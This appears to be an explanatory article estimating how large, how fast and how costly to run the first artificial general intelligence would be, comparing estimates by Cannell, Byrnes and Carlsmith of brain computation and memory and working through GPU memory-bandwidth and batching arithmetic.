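# How fast the first AGI would run: estimating its size, speed and computing cost

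## What the claim says and the quantities it uses

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. People who forecast when AGI will arrive also try to forecast how fast it would run. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, and no human supervisor could keep up with it. People would have more time to react to a machine that thinks at human speed, though a million such machines would still have very large effects. These forecasts are part of the debate over AI takeoff, which is about how long it would take to get from systems that match people to systems that far exceed them.

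One argument for very high speed compares the clock rates of chips with the firing rates of neurons. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, put the upper firing rate of neurons at about 1,000 per second in *Brain Efficiency* (January 2022), against nearly a billion cycles per second for a computer chip, a ratio of about a million. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, started from more typical synaptic rates of 1 to 100 per second, which makes the ratio even larger, but called this way of thinking about cognitive speed misleading. The brain has a physical synapse for every connection, and they can all work at the same time. A chip has far fewer arithmetic units than a large network has connections, so it has to process the connections in turn, which uses up most of its speed.

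Cannell concludes that the first AGI would need a network about as large as the brain and would run near the speed of human thought on the hardware available to its builders. He also concludes that the hardware needed to hold one copy could run many, about a thousand in his 2022 account.

These parts rest on different grounds, so a critic can reject one and keep the others. Brain-scale size is a claim about what intelligence requires, and the evidence for it comes from neuroscience and the record of machine learning. Near-human speed is mostly a claim about chips. Many copies are possible because copies of one system can share one set of stored numbers, which would also be true of a much smaller network. If an AGI needed only a hundredth of the brain's connections, its owners could use the large amount of spare hardware to run it faster or to run more copies.

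The claim is also limited to the first AGIs, which Cannell thinks will probably not be fast. He does not hold that physics forbids fast minds. He expects early AGI to run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI systems now run, and later AGI to run on "neuromorphic" hardware, which puts memory and arithmetic in the same place, as the brain does. In the discussion under his 2022 essay, he imagined a conventional machine that runs 1,000 copies of a single mind at human speed, and a neuromorphic machine at the same price that runs 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 different minds at a hundred times human speed.

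### The basic quantities

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts. A network's size is the number of its weights or the memory they fill in bytes, and the two numbers are the same if each weight takes one byte. In comparisons with the brain, a weight stands for a synapse. Many large language models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their weights, called the active weights, for any one piece of text. The active weights determine how much arithmetic the model does, while the full set determines how much memory it fills.

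A pass is one run of a signal through the whole network. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and it needs about one pass for each token it writes unless its operators use special methods. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model must finish one pass before it begins the next. Latency is the time one step takes before the next can start. Serial speed is the number of these dependent passes or tokens that one copy of the model completes per second. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 75 words per second.

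A copy is one running instance of a trained system. Each copy has its own task and short-term memory, but many copies can use the same stored weights. Throughput is the total work all copies do per second, and people easily mistake it for the speed of a single copy. If a machine serves 1,000 users at 50 tokens per second each, its throughput is 50,000 tokens per second. Each user still gets only 50 tokens per second, so a single copy takes almost 17 minutes to produce a chain of reasoning 50,000 tokens long.

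Engineers measure the arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. A network normally does two FLOP per active weight in each pass, because it multiplies the incoming signal by the weight and adds the result to a running sum. The chip must first fetch the weight from memory, and its memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, limits how fast it can do this. The standard remedy is batching, in which the chip runs many copies of the network together and uses each weight it fetches for all of them.

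A system runs in real time when it takes as long as a person would to do the same thinking. A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, exists when the world has far more computing power than a newly invented AGI needs. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which argues for a low requirement, explains that some people fear an overhang because existing chips and data centres could run the algorithms almost as soon as somebody has them. They also fear that coordinating any response becomes harder the more of this hardware there is and the more people control it.

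### Cannell's formula and the question behind it

Cannell wrote down the relation between these quantities in 2015, in answer to a reader's question. He had argued in his essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the brain is largely a general-purpose learning system, and that AGI could arrive at about the time engineers can build and train networks with computing power similar to the brain's. Near the end of the essay, he said that software at the time could already run a network of 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections on a single GPU.

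A commenter asked why Cannell had earlier suggested 1,000 GPUs, when a brain with 150 trillion synapses would take 15,000 at 10 billion connections per GPU. Cannell replied that an AGI need not reproduce the brain's circuits. Neurons are slow, so the brain uses wide, shallow circuits to reach its answers in few steps. Fast chips can take more steps and therefore use smaller circuits. Synapses are also noisy and redundant. He thought efficient future technology might need only about a hundredth of the arithmetic of 1,000 GPUs, and that a hardware overhang might already be starting.

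The commenter wanted to know "how much of a speed superintelligence the first AGI will likely be". A company like Google could easily spend $100 million on 100,000 GPUs. If 1,000 GPUs can run one mind at human speed, 100,000 should make the first AGI at least 100 times faster than a person. Better software might later raise that to 10,000 times on the same machines.

Cannell began his answer by calling his own remark about 10 billion connections per GPU a gross oversimplification. In its place he offered a formula:

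B × FLOP/s = M × F × N

FLOP/s is the rated arithmetic speed of the hardware. M is the number of copies, F the number of passes each copy makes per second, and N the number of connections in the network. The right-hand side is therefore the number of connection updates per second across all copies. Cannell counted one FLOP for each update, whereas the usual count today is two. B is the efficiency of the software. It equals 1 when the hardware does useful work at its full rated speed and falls below 1 when the arithmetic units sit idle. It can rise above 1 if clever software gets the same result with fewer operations.

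Cannell's example used a high-end GPU of the time, rated at 10¹² FLOP/s, and a network of 10⁹ connections. With 100 copies at 10 passes per second, the right-hand side is 100 × 10 × 10⁹ = 10¹², so B is 1 and the chip is fully busy. Cannell estimated that with a single copy, the same chip would manage only about 50 passes per second. The right-hand side is then 1 × 50 × 10⁹ = 5 × 10¹⁰, so B is 0.05. Running one copy instead of 100 makes that copy five times faster but cuts the chip's useful work by 95%. Cannell attributed this to memory and bandwidth, because fetching a weight for one copy takes nearly as long as fetching it for a hundred. His figure of 50 passes per second is rough and he gave no measurement for it, but the effect is real and well known to engineers.

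A reply under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* says that a more recent gaming GPU, the RTX 4090, can reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or more, about as many operations per second as some estimates give for the brain's synapses. But it reaches that speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies large blocks of numbers together, and the brain's activity is very sparse. A chip's rated speed is an upper limit, and how close a system gets to it depends on the kind of work.

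The commenter's reasoning could go wrong by treating B as constant, because B is high when M is large and low when M is 1. M and F enter the formula in the same way, so a hundredfold increase in hardware can support a hundred times as many copies or a hundred times the speed, as long as B stays the same.

For a human-level system, Cannell called a network of 10¹² connections at 10 passes per second "borderline plausible" and thought 10¹³ connections at 100 passes per second more realistic. The larger network needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at full efficiency, which is the output of 1,000 GPUs from 2015, the number the commenter started with. On 100,000 GPUs, the formula then gives 100 copies, each running at its normal 100 passes per second. If the owner ran only one copy, and B fell to 0.05 as it did on the single chip, that copy would make 500 passes per second. This is five times its normal speed, while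 the commenter had expected a hundred times. Even the fivefold figure is too high, because it ignores the time that 100,000 chips would lose in sending results to one another.

### From 2015 to 2022

Cannell did not draw that conclusion in 2015. When someone suggested a mind a hundred times faster than a person, and perhaps ten thousand times faster with later software, he answered that it sounded about right, but he attached several conditions. He said that 1,000 GPUs equaled one brain only "in an amortized rough sense", meaning as an average over many copies sharing the hardware. A group of 100,000 GPUs would be larger than the biggest supercomputers of the day, and probably too large for additional chips to add useful speed. He thought a sudden speed-up was possible, but only after some minimum of progress in hardware and software.

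He also thought the research itself would cost far more than $100 million. He guessed that it would need a million trial "lifetimes" of ten years each, and that each year of AGI life would take ten GPU-years. That comes to 100 million GPU-years, or about $100 billion at $1,000 per GPU-year. If the research were spread over five years, it would end with enough hardware for about a million AGIs. He expected this population to matter nearly as much as raw speed, because copies that share one network also share what any of them learns.

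By January 2022 Cannell had become much more definite. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a single GPU of 2021 can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at low brain speeds, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. An owner therefore needs about 1,000 GPUs to store the network, and those GPUs can do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell rejected the idea that adding more chips would make a mind run faster. He wrote that a million GPUs would run a million copies, spread over a thousand different brain-sized networks, rather than one mind a thousand times faster.

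Cannell interpreted much the same arithmetic differently in 2015 and 2022. In 2015 he treated B as a matter of software and believed it was roughly doubling every year. If the B of a single copy had risen at that rate from 0.05, it would have reached 1 in a little over four years, and the penalty for running one copy alone would have disappeared. In 2022 he attributed the penalty to chip designs that keep memory and arithmetic separate, and expected that further progress with such chips would not help much. Whether the first AGI would be fast depends largely on which interpretation is correct.

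Another commenter asked Cannell why 300 GPUs should run 300 copies of a brain-sized network at human speed when they could run one copy 300 times faster. The commenter assumed that each GPU does as many operations per second as the brain but has 300 times less memory. Together, 300 of them can hold one such network, and each could run its own part of it, as regions of the brain do. The commenter also doubted that 300 thoughts at a time were worth much more than one if they all had to end up in a single working memory. Cannell answered that GPUs reach their rated speed only when they do the same step for many cases together. A single brain-like network with a single stream of thought does not provide enough cases, so it would run in real time at best. He made an exception for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They can process many positions in a text at once,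 which permits what he called a huge speed-up, but they are limited in how far later steps can use the results of earlier ones. The exception matters because transformers are the systems that have come closest to general intelligence so far.

### Two worked cases

Two invented systems put numbers on the argument. Case A is brain-scale and follows Cannell's picture. It has 10¹³ one-byte connections and uses all of them in every pass, and ten passes per second counts as real time. Its size is a tenth of the roughly 100 trillion synapses that *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* gives for the human brain, and matches the network that Cannell called more realistic in 2015. He paired that network with 100 passes per second, and using his rate would multiply the computation needed for real time by ten.

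Case B resembles a large sparse language model of 2026. It has 10¹² one-byte weights, of which 5 × 10¹⁰, or one in twenty, are active for each token. At two FLOP per active weight, it needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

| | Case A: brain-scale | Case B: sparse language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10¹³ | 10¹² |
| Memory for the weights | 10 terabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Weights used in one pass | 10¹³ (all) | 5 × 10¹⁰ (5%) |
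| Arithmetic in one pass | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP | 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Real time | 10 passes per second, by assumption | depends on how much thinking a token represents |

Case A needs ten times the memory of case B but 200 times the arithmetic per pass, because it uses all its weights on every pass and case B does not. At ten passes per second, one copy of case A does 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work. The definition gives no such figure for case B, because people do not think in tokens. Finding how many tokens per second amount to human speed requires comparing the model with people at actual tasks. Both cases are illustrations, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow and change. Nobody knows whether a system like either of them would be an AGI.

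The estimate starts with the AGI's size, because memory and arithmetic both depend on it. One can then work out what hardware a given speed requires, and how fast a single copy could run if its owner were willing to waste most of the hardware's capacity. Interpreting that speed requires comparing it with how long people take to do the same work. The next quantity is the number of copies, which depends on how much hardware the developers own when they succeed. Training time needs a separate estimate, since a system that runs quickly may still take months to learn. The final step is to estimate how the number of copies and their speed grow after the first AGI exists, as its owners buy more chips and improve the software.

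## Estimating how large the system must be

An estimate of an AGI's size has two parts: the memory that its weights fill, in bytes, and the arithmetic that one copy does per second when it thinks at human speed, in FLOP/s. The memory determines how many chips an owner must buy to run even one copy, and the arithmetic determines how much of those chips' capacity that copy uses.

An estimate of the system's size must cover memory as well as operations per second, as a dispute between Cannell and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, shows. Both put the brain's activity at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to the rated speed of one RTX 4090. But Cannell puts its memory at about 10 terabytes, while Byrnes thought in 2023 that everything an adult has learned would fit in 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so by Byrnes's estimate one card could hold an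 AGI and run it at about human speed. By Cannell's, it would take more than 400 cards to hold the network, and on paper those cards could do the arithmetic for about 350 copies.

### Counting the brain's operations

Most estimates of how much arithmetic the system must do start from the human brain, because it can do all the tasks in question. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that the brain can do. Examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

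Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike that arrives at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The core of the method is a multiplication:

synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

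Carlsmith uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses. A more recent essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives 170 trillion synapses for 86 billion neurons, near the bottom of his range. Byrnes also prefers the low end. He traced the 10¹⁵ figure partly to a calculation that assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, although many neurons have far fewer.

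The firing rate accounts for more of the disagreement among published estimates. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and many older calculations used 100 as the average. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 1998 and arrived at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith considers that average much too high, mainly because spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain's energy supply allows cortical neurons an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if every assumption minimizes the energy used per spike. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, which lowers estimates like Bostrom's by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

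The last factor is the number of FLOP needed to model one spike at one synapse. The simplest model needs only one, to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. But the effect of a spike also rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one engineer, Rahul Sarpeshkar, allowed 40 FLOP for that. Carlsmith uses a range of 1 to 100 FLOP, which leaves room for details he may have missed. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

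A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. This can add substantially to the computation even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may update every neuron a thousand times per second, whereas a typical synapse receives at most one spike per second. A standard simple model of a neuron needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ neurons need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, which brings the total to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider that much detail unnecessary. He also allows for learning and slower chemical signals, and guesses that neither would push the total outside the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

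He checked this range with three other methods:

- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. An image classifier that handles ten pictures per second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that full human performance would take 100 times as much and that this work occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes these inputs as "very made-up". Detailed models of the retina point higher, to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰.
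- The limit method uses the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. It points to a ceiling of around 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP/s.
- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. One such estimate, by the research group AI Impacts, comes to between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet it.

Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the work, concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He acknowledges that these bounds are loose. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. Neuroscientists also struggle to work out what a circuit does, even with perfect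 access to it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the field's standard methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not recover how the chip processes information.

### How much memory a brain-sized network fills

Carlsmith estimated only the arithmetic required. He assumed the computer has all the memory and memory bandwidth it can use, and warned that his figures therefore cannot show which real machines could do the job.

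The memory needed depends on how many bits it takes to record the strength of one synapse. *Brain Efficiency*, by Cannell, uses about five bits, based on measurements in the hippocampus. Carlsmith lists estimates as low as a quarter of a bit. At five bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay made a similar estimate of 68 terabytes, from 68 billion neurons with 1,000 one-byte connections each. He thought a machine with that much memory would need 960 data-centre GPUs and cost perhaps $50 million. This fits Cannell's statement that one brain-sized network needs about 1,000 GPUs. Cannell also gives a rounder figure of 10 terabytes, which is slightly less than one bit per synapse. If the brain is the right model, anything from about 10 to 100 terabytes is therefore defensible, depending on the precision of a synapse.

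Cannell accepts a median estimate of 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second for his calculation. He stresses that these operations are sparse, meaning that only a small, changing fraction of synapses is active at any moment.

Cannell offers several reasons why a general learner would need a network this large. In *Brain Efficiency* he argues that a learning machine must at least be able to store its history of observations. By his estimate, the information that reaches a person's senses over a lifetime, after compression, roughly equals what the synapses can hold, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. He also argues that a machine with a fixed energy budget can have either a huge memory that it reads slowly or a small memory that it reads quickly, and that the huge memory makes the learner more powerful. As evidence he points to primates, whales and elephants, which separately evolved both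 very large brains and lifespans of more than 40 years.

In his replies to Byrnes, Cannell also says that a larger network learns more from each example, so a designer can make up for scarce data with size. Animals can add synapses easily but gather experience slowly, so evolution produced large networks. Developers of language models have plenty of text but little memory on each chip, so they build smaller networks and train them for longer.

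This last argument explains why brains are large, but it weakens the claim that an AGI must be large too. If size and data can replace each other, a developer with enough data can build something smaller than a brain. The argument from stored history also leaves room for a smaller system, because people forget most of what they see and a computer can keep records on a disk outside the network. The animal comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Cannell credits the long-finned pilot whale with about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, against about 20 billion in a human. Whales do no science, so a large cortex is not sufficient, and three kinds of large-brained animal cannot show that it is necessary.

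### Byrnes's case for a single gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single January 2023 gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run human-level AGI at 20% of human speed or faster.

Byrnes and Cannell were asking about different moments. The AGI Byrnes has in mind must match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing science and technology, which is harder than doing nearly all the intellectual work people do. But he also gives researchers about three years to improve the software after the method becomes widely known, and the first AGI would not have had that time. Byrnes considered the objection that only the first, inefficient systems matter and did not accept it, partly because he thinks a startup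 or university group with modest hardware might well find the crucial algorithm. That is possible, but his 75% still does not apply directly to the first AGI.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's multiplication and takes the low end for synapses and for FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He argues that even this is too high, because it is the arithmetic needed to imitate neurons, and an engineer who understood the brain's method could carry it out directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly had trouble reaching full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, yet looser imitations had played the same games well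 on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's method could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of about 100, though he says he has no justification for that number. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound.

Others think Byrnes's estimate of the computation per synapse is far too low. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, argued in response for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

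On memory, Byrnes does not count synapses at all. He tries to estimate how much a person knows:

1. About a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge that a language model also has, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world.
2. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights. Byrnes guesses that engineers could compress it to 100 gigabytes without much loss.
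3. He guesses that GPT-3 contains about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any one person. A person's share is then 1 gigabyte, or about 10¹⁰ bits.
4. If a tenth of the cortex holds 1 gigabyte, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or 10¹¹ bits. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

As a check, Byrnes notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems to him too high if anything. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times per second. Byrnes thinks that is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought, especially since people seem to use only a small part of their memories at any moment.

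The estimate depends most on the third step, which has the least support. One commenter objected that this step nearly assumes the conclusion, because nobody knows how much capacity human-level ability requires. Cannell also found it implausible that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much linguistic knowledge as a person, given that people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people excel at working out how to do things they have never done, and that this ability comes more from how the brain learns than from how much it stores.

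In June 2024 Byrnes corrected his estimate after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might take about 3 gigabytes after compression. Byrnes now felt comfortable only with an upper limit of about 100 gigabytes, or 10¹² bits. He kept his 75%, arguing that his reasoning had left room for such a change. But 100 gigabytes does not fit in the memory of an RTX 4090, and even if it did, the card would take a tenth of a second to read it all. If the true figure is near the new limit, his conclusion depends on being able to keep most memories in slower storage until the system needs them.

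### Whether an efficient network can also be compact

Cannell's main reply is that how much a brain knows does not determine how large its circuits must be. He says the brain's information may well compress to far less than 10¹⁴ bytes, but a circuit that runs efficiently is never compact.

Cannell illustrates this with computer graphics. A program can store a three-dimensional scene in the weights of a small neural network, which takes little memory, but it then has to run the whole network to find the colour at a single point. If it instead stores the scene in a large table or a branching index, it can find the point in a few steps, using much more memory and much less arithmetic. Cannell believes that the brain works like the table, with a very large number of synapses of which few are active at a time. A language model such as GPT-3 is more like the small network, since it uses every weight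 for every token.

Byrnes answered that if the brain uses extra memory to reduce arithmetic, it should need fewer operations per thought than GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a step that might correspond to one thought. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds and occupies a tenth of a cortex that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much. Cannell repeated the calculation with 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain and got 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, against about 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3. He considers the two equal within the uncertainty, and adds that the brain learned its language from far less text. The comparison is weak evidence because its result changes by a factor of ten depending on the assumed firing rate, and nobody has shown that one step of GPT-3 accomplishes as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

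Byrnes moved partway towards Cannell's view in his 2024 corrections. He wrote that he had not clearly distinguished the useful information in a network from the network's capacity. A system that is still learning may need to keep track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. That takes far more room than the knowledge it ends up with. Byrnes also believes that a real AGI must keep learning while it works, so it could not discard the extra room after training. He still expects the extra capacity to matter in less than 1% of the brain's operations, and expects engineers to find ways around the problem.

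Cannell's reply refutes the inference from "a person knows 10 gigabytes" to "an AGI fits in 10 gigabytes", but it does not show that an AGI needs 10 terabytes. The trade he describes between memory and arithmetic can go either way, and builders who use GPUs have good reason to save memory, because GPUs offer a great deal of arithmetic per byte of memory. Cannell says that a shortage of memory has pushed language models towards smaller sizes. An AGI built for GPUs could therefore be more compact than a brain, and would do more arithmetic per byte.

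### Estimates further out

Some people have proposed much lower figures than Byrnes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human engineers could eventually fit AGI on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He doubts that enough knowledge of the world would fit in the 286's maximum of 16 megabytes of memory, and he cites an objection that the chip could not even process live video. Even if Yudkowsky is right about what is eventually possible, his claims have little bearing on what the first builders will need.

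When Byrnes wrote in early 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times his own. Their estimate was for an AGI on a par with humans, measured five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspected that an enormous and wasteful language model could meet this standard without passing his harder von Neumann test, so the two estimates may describe different kinds of machine.

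| | Memory for the weights | Arithmetic at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2020 | no estimate | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, centre 10¹⁵ |
| Cannell | about 10 terabytes; about 60 at five bits per synapse | 10¹⁴ sparse operations per second |
| Byrnes, 2023 | at most 10 gigabytes; 100 after his correction | at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Metaculus median, early 2023 | no estimate | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Case A | 10 terabytes | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
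| Case B | 1 terabyte | 10¹¹ FLOP for each token |

The memory estimates differ by a factor of several thousand. Most of the arithmetic estimates are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Case A is at Cannell's end of the range for memory and near the low end for arithmetic. Case B has no fixed human speed yet. At 100 tokens per second it does 10¹³ FLOP/s, and it would have to produce 10,000 tokens per second to reach Carlsmith's central estimate.

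### What existing language models suggest

We can use language models to test the premise that broad ability requires a network as large as the brain. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, has about 1.05 trillion weights, of which about 49 billion are active for each token. Case B has almost the same proportions. Counting one weight per synapse, the model is about a hundredth of the size of a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. Models of this class can hold a conversation, translate and write working programs. Any task that such a model does as well as a person does not need 10¹⁴ weights, so these models are evidence against the premise even if they are not AGIs. Supporters of the premise can still reply that a brain-sized network would provide whatever abilities these models lack.

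Cannell's view of language models points to a smaller size than 10¹⁴. In his exchange with Byrnes, he says experiments have shown that the language areas of the cortex and language models compute mostly the same thing. Another commenter looked at one of the studies he cited and thought it showed something much weaker, that the two respond to the same words in similar ways. Suppose Cannell is right and the language areas make up about a tenth of the cortex, as both he and Byrnes assume. They would then have about 10¹³ synapses, and GPT-3 would be doing similar work with 175 billion weights, so each weight would replace nearly 60 synapses. At that ratio, a whole brain of 10¹⁴ synapses corresponds to fewer than 2 trillion weights, which is close to the size of Mistral Large 4. GPT-3 wrote less reliably than an educated adult and needed far more text to learn from, so each weight probably replaces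 fewer synapses than this. Cannell would add that enlarging a language model is like enlarging only the language areas, and that an AGI also needs the work of the other areas.

Once an ability has appeared in a large network, developers can reproduce it in a much smaller one. Cannell's point about data suggests one method, which is to train a smaller network for longer. Byrnes mentions another, common in machine learning, in which developers train a large network first and then either compress it or train a small network to imitate it. This works better than training a small network from the start. These methods suggest that the first AGI will be a large network and that smaller versions will follow, which is also why Byrnes's allowance of three years matters so much.

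The largest gap in the evidence concerns closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish how many total or active weights their leading systems have, or how many bytes they use to store each weight. Outsiders can try to estimate these numbers from prices and response speeds, but a company can change either for business reasons. The sizes of open models are known, but those of the most capable systems are mostly guesses.

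### Mistakes to avoid

Comparisons between brains and artificial networks often treat one synapse as equal to one weight, which may overestimate the size of the network needed. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small columns of cells, each of which handles a tiny part of the field of view. Byrnes thinks each column has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas an artificial network for images can learn this once and apply the same weights everywhere. He also describes a theory in which about ten neighbouring synapses must receive spikes together to have an effect, and so act as a single connection. Treating a synapse as one weight could also underestimate the size needed, because a synapse changes as it learns and responds to the timing of signals. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP per spike allows for the possibility that such details matter.

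The first AGI could also be smaller than a brain estimate suggests. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge in order to build a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. For example, Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million weights can play chess at a superhuman level, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Evolution also had to work within limits on energy, volume and growth that do not bind engineers in the same way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, the minimum for the full range of human work would be closer to the brain's own figure. The first AGI could also be larger than the brain's figure. Carlsmith's estimates assume the right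 software, and Byrnes gives a missing principle as his main reason for doubt. Researchers might fail to discover something that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with a larger system.

Ignoring sparsity can raise the estimate of required computation a thousandfold. If a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, the brain does about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Cannell estimates that a GPU processing the same network as dense blocks of numbers would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because it would have to process ten times as many connections, most of them zeros, 100 times per second. The engineer who arrived at 68 terabytes also assumed that every connection is updated 1,000 times per second, which gave him 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Case A uses all its weights on every pass, whereas only 1% to 10% of the brain's synapses receive a spike in any tenth of a second, at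 rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Case B is closer to the brain in this respect because it uses only 5% of its weights per token, but it still needs memory for all of them because successive tokens use different weights.

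## Working out what a given speed costs

Multiplying an AGI's size by its speed gives the amount of arithmetic it must do, but not the cost. At ten passes per second, one copy of case A does 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, is rated at ten times that speed for one-byte numbers, but a single H100 cannot run even one copy because the weights fill 10 terabytes and the chip holds 0.08. The cost therefore also depends on how many chips it takes to hold the weights, how long those chips take to read them, and how many copies share each reading.

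### From a lone copy to a full batch

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out these limits for language models. Inference means running a trained model. Erdil lists the H100 as having 80 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second and a rated speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on one-byte numbers.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, just fits on one H100 if each weight takes one byte. The chip must use every weight once to write a token. Its arithmetic units can hold only a tiny part of the network at a time, so it has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. At 3.3 terabytes per second, this takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes 0.07 milliseconds. A single copy therefore writes at most 47 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time.

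With batching, a second copy working on a different text uses the same fetched weights, and the chip finishes both passes in the same 21 milliseconds. The second copy costs almost nothing extra, and neither does the third or the fiftieth. The extra copies stop being free when their combined arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Erdil expresses this as a choice between two times:

time for one pass = the larger of (weights in bytes ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × copies ÷ FLOP/s)

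Setting the two times equal gives the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit:

copies = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

For the H100 with one-byte weights, this is 2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²), or about 300 copies. The number of weights cancels out, so for any network that uses all its weights, the answer depends only on the chip and the number of bytes per weight.

With 300 copies on the chip, each one still writes 47 tokens per second, and together they write about 14,000. With 600 copies, each runs at half that speed and the total stays the same. With fewer than 300, each copy runs no faster, but each token costs more. If an H100 rents for $2 per hour, as Erdil assumes, a million tokens cost about $12 with one copy running and 4 cents with 300.

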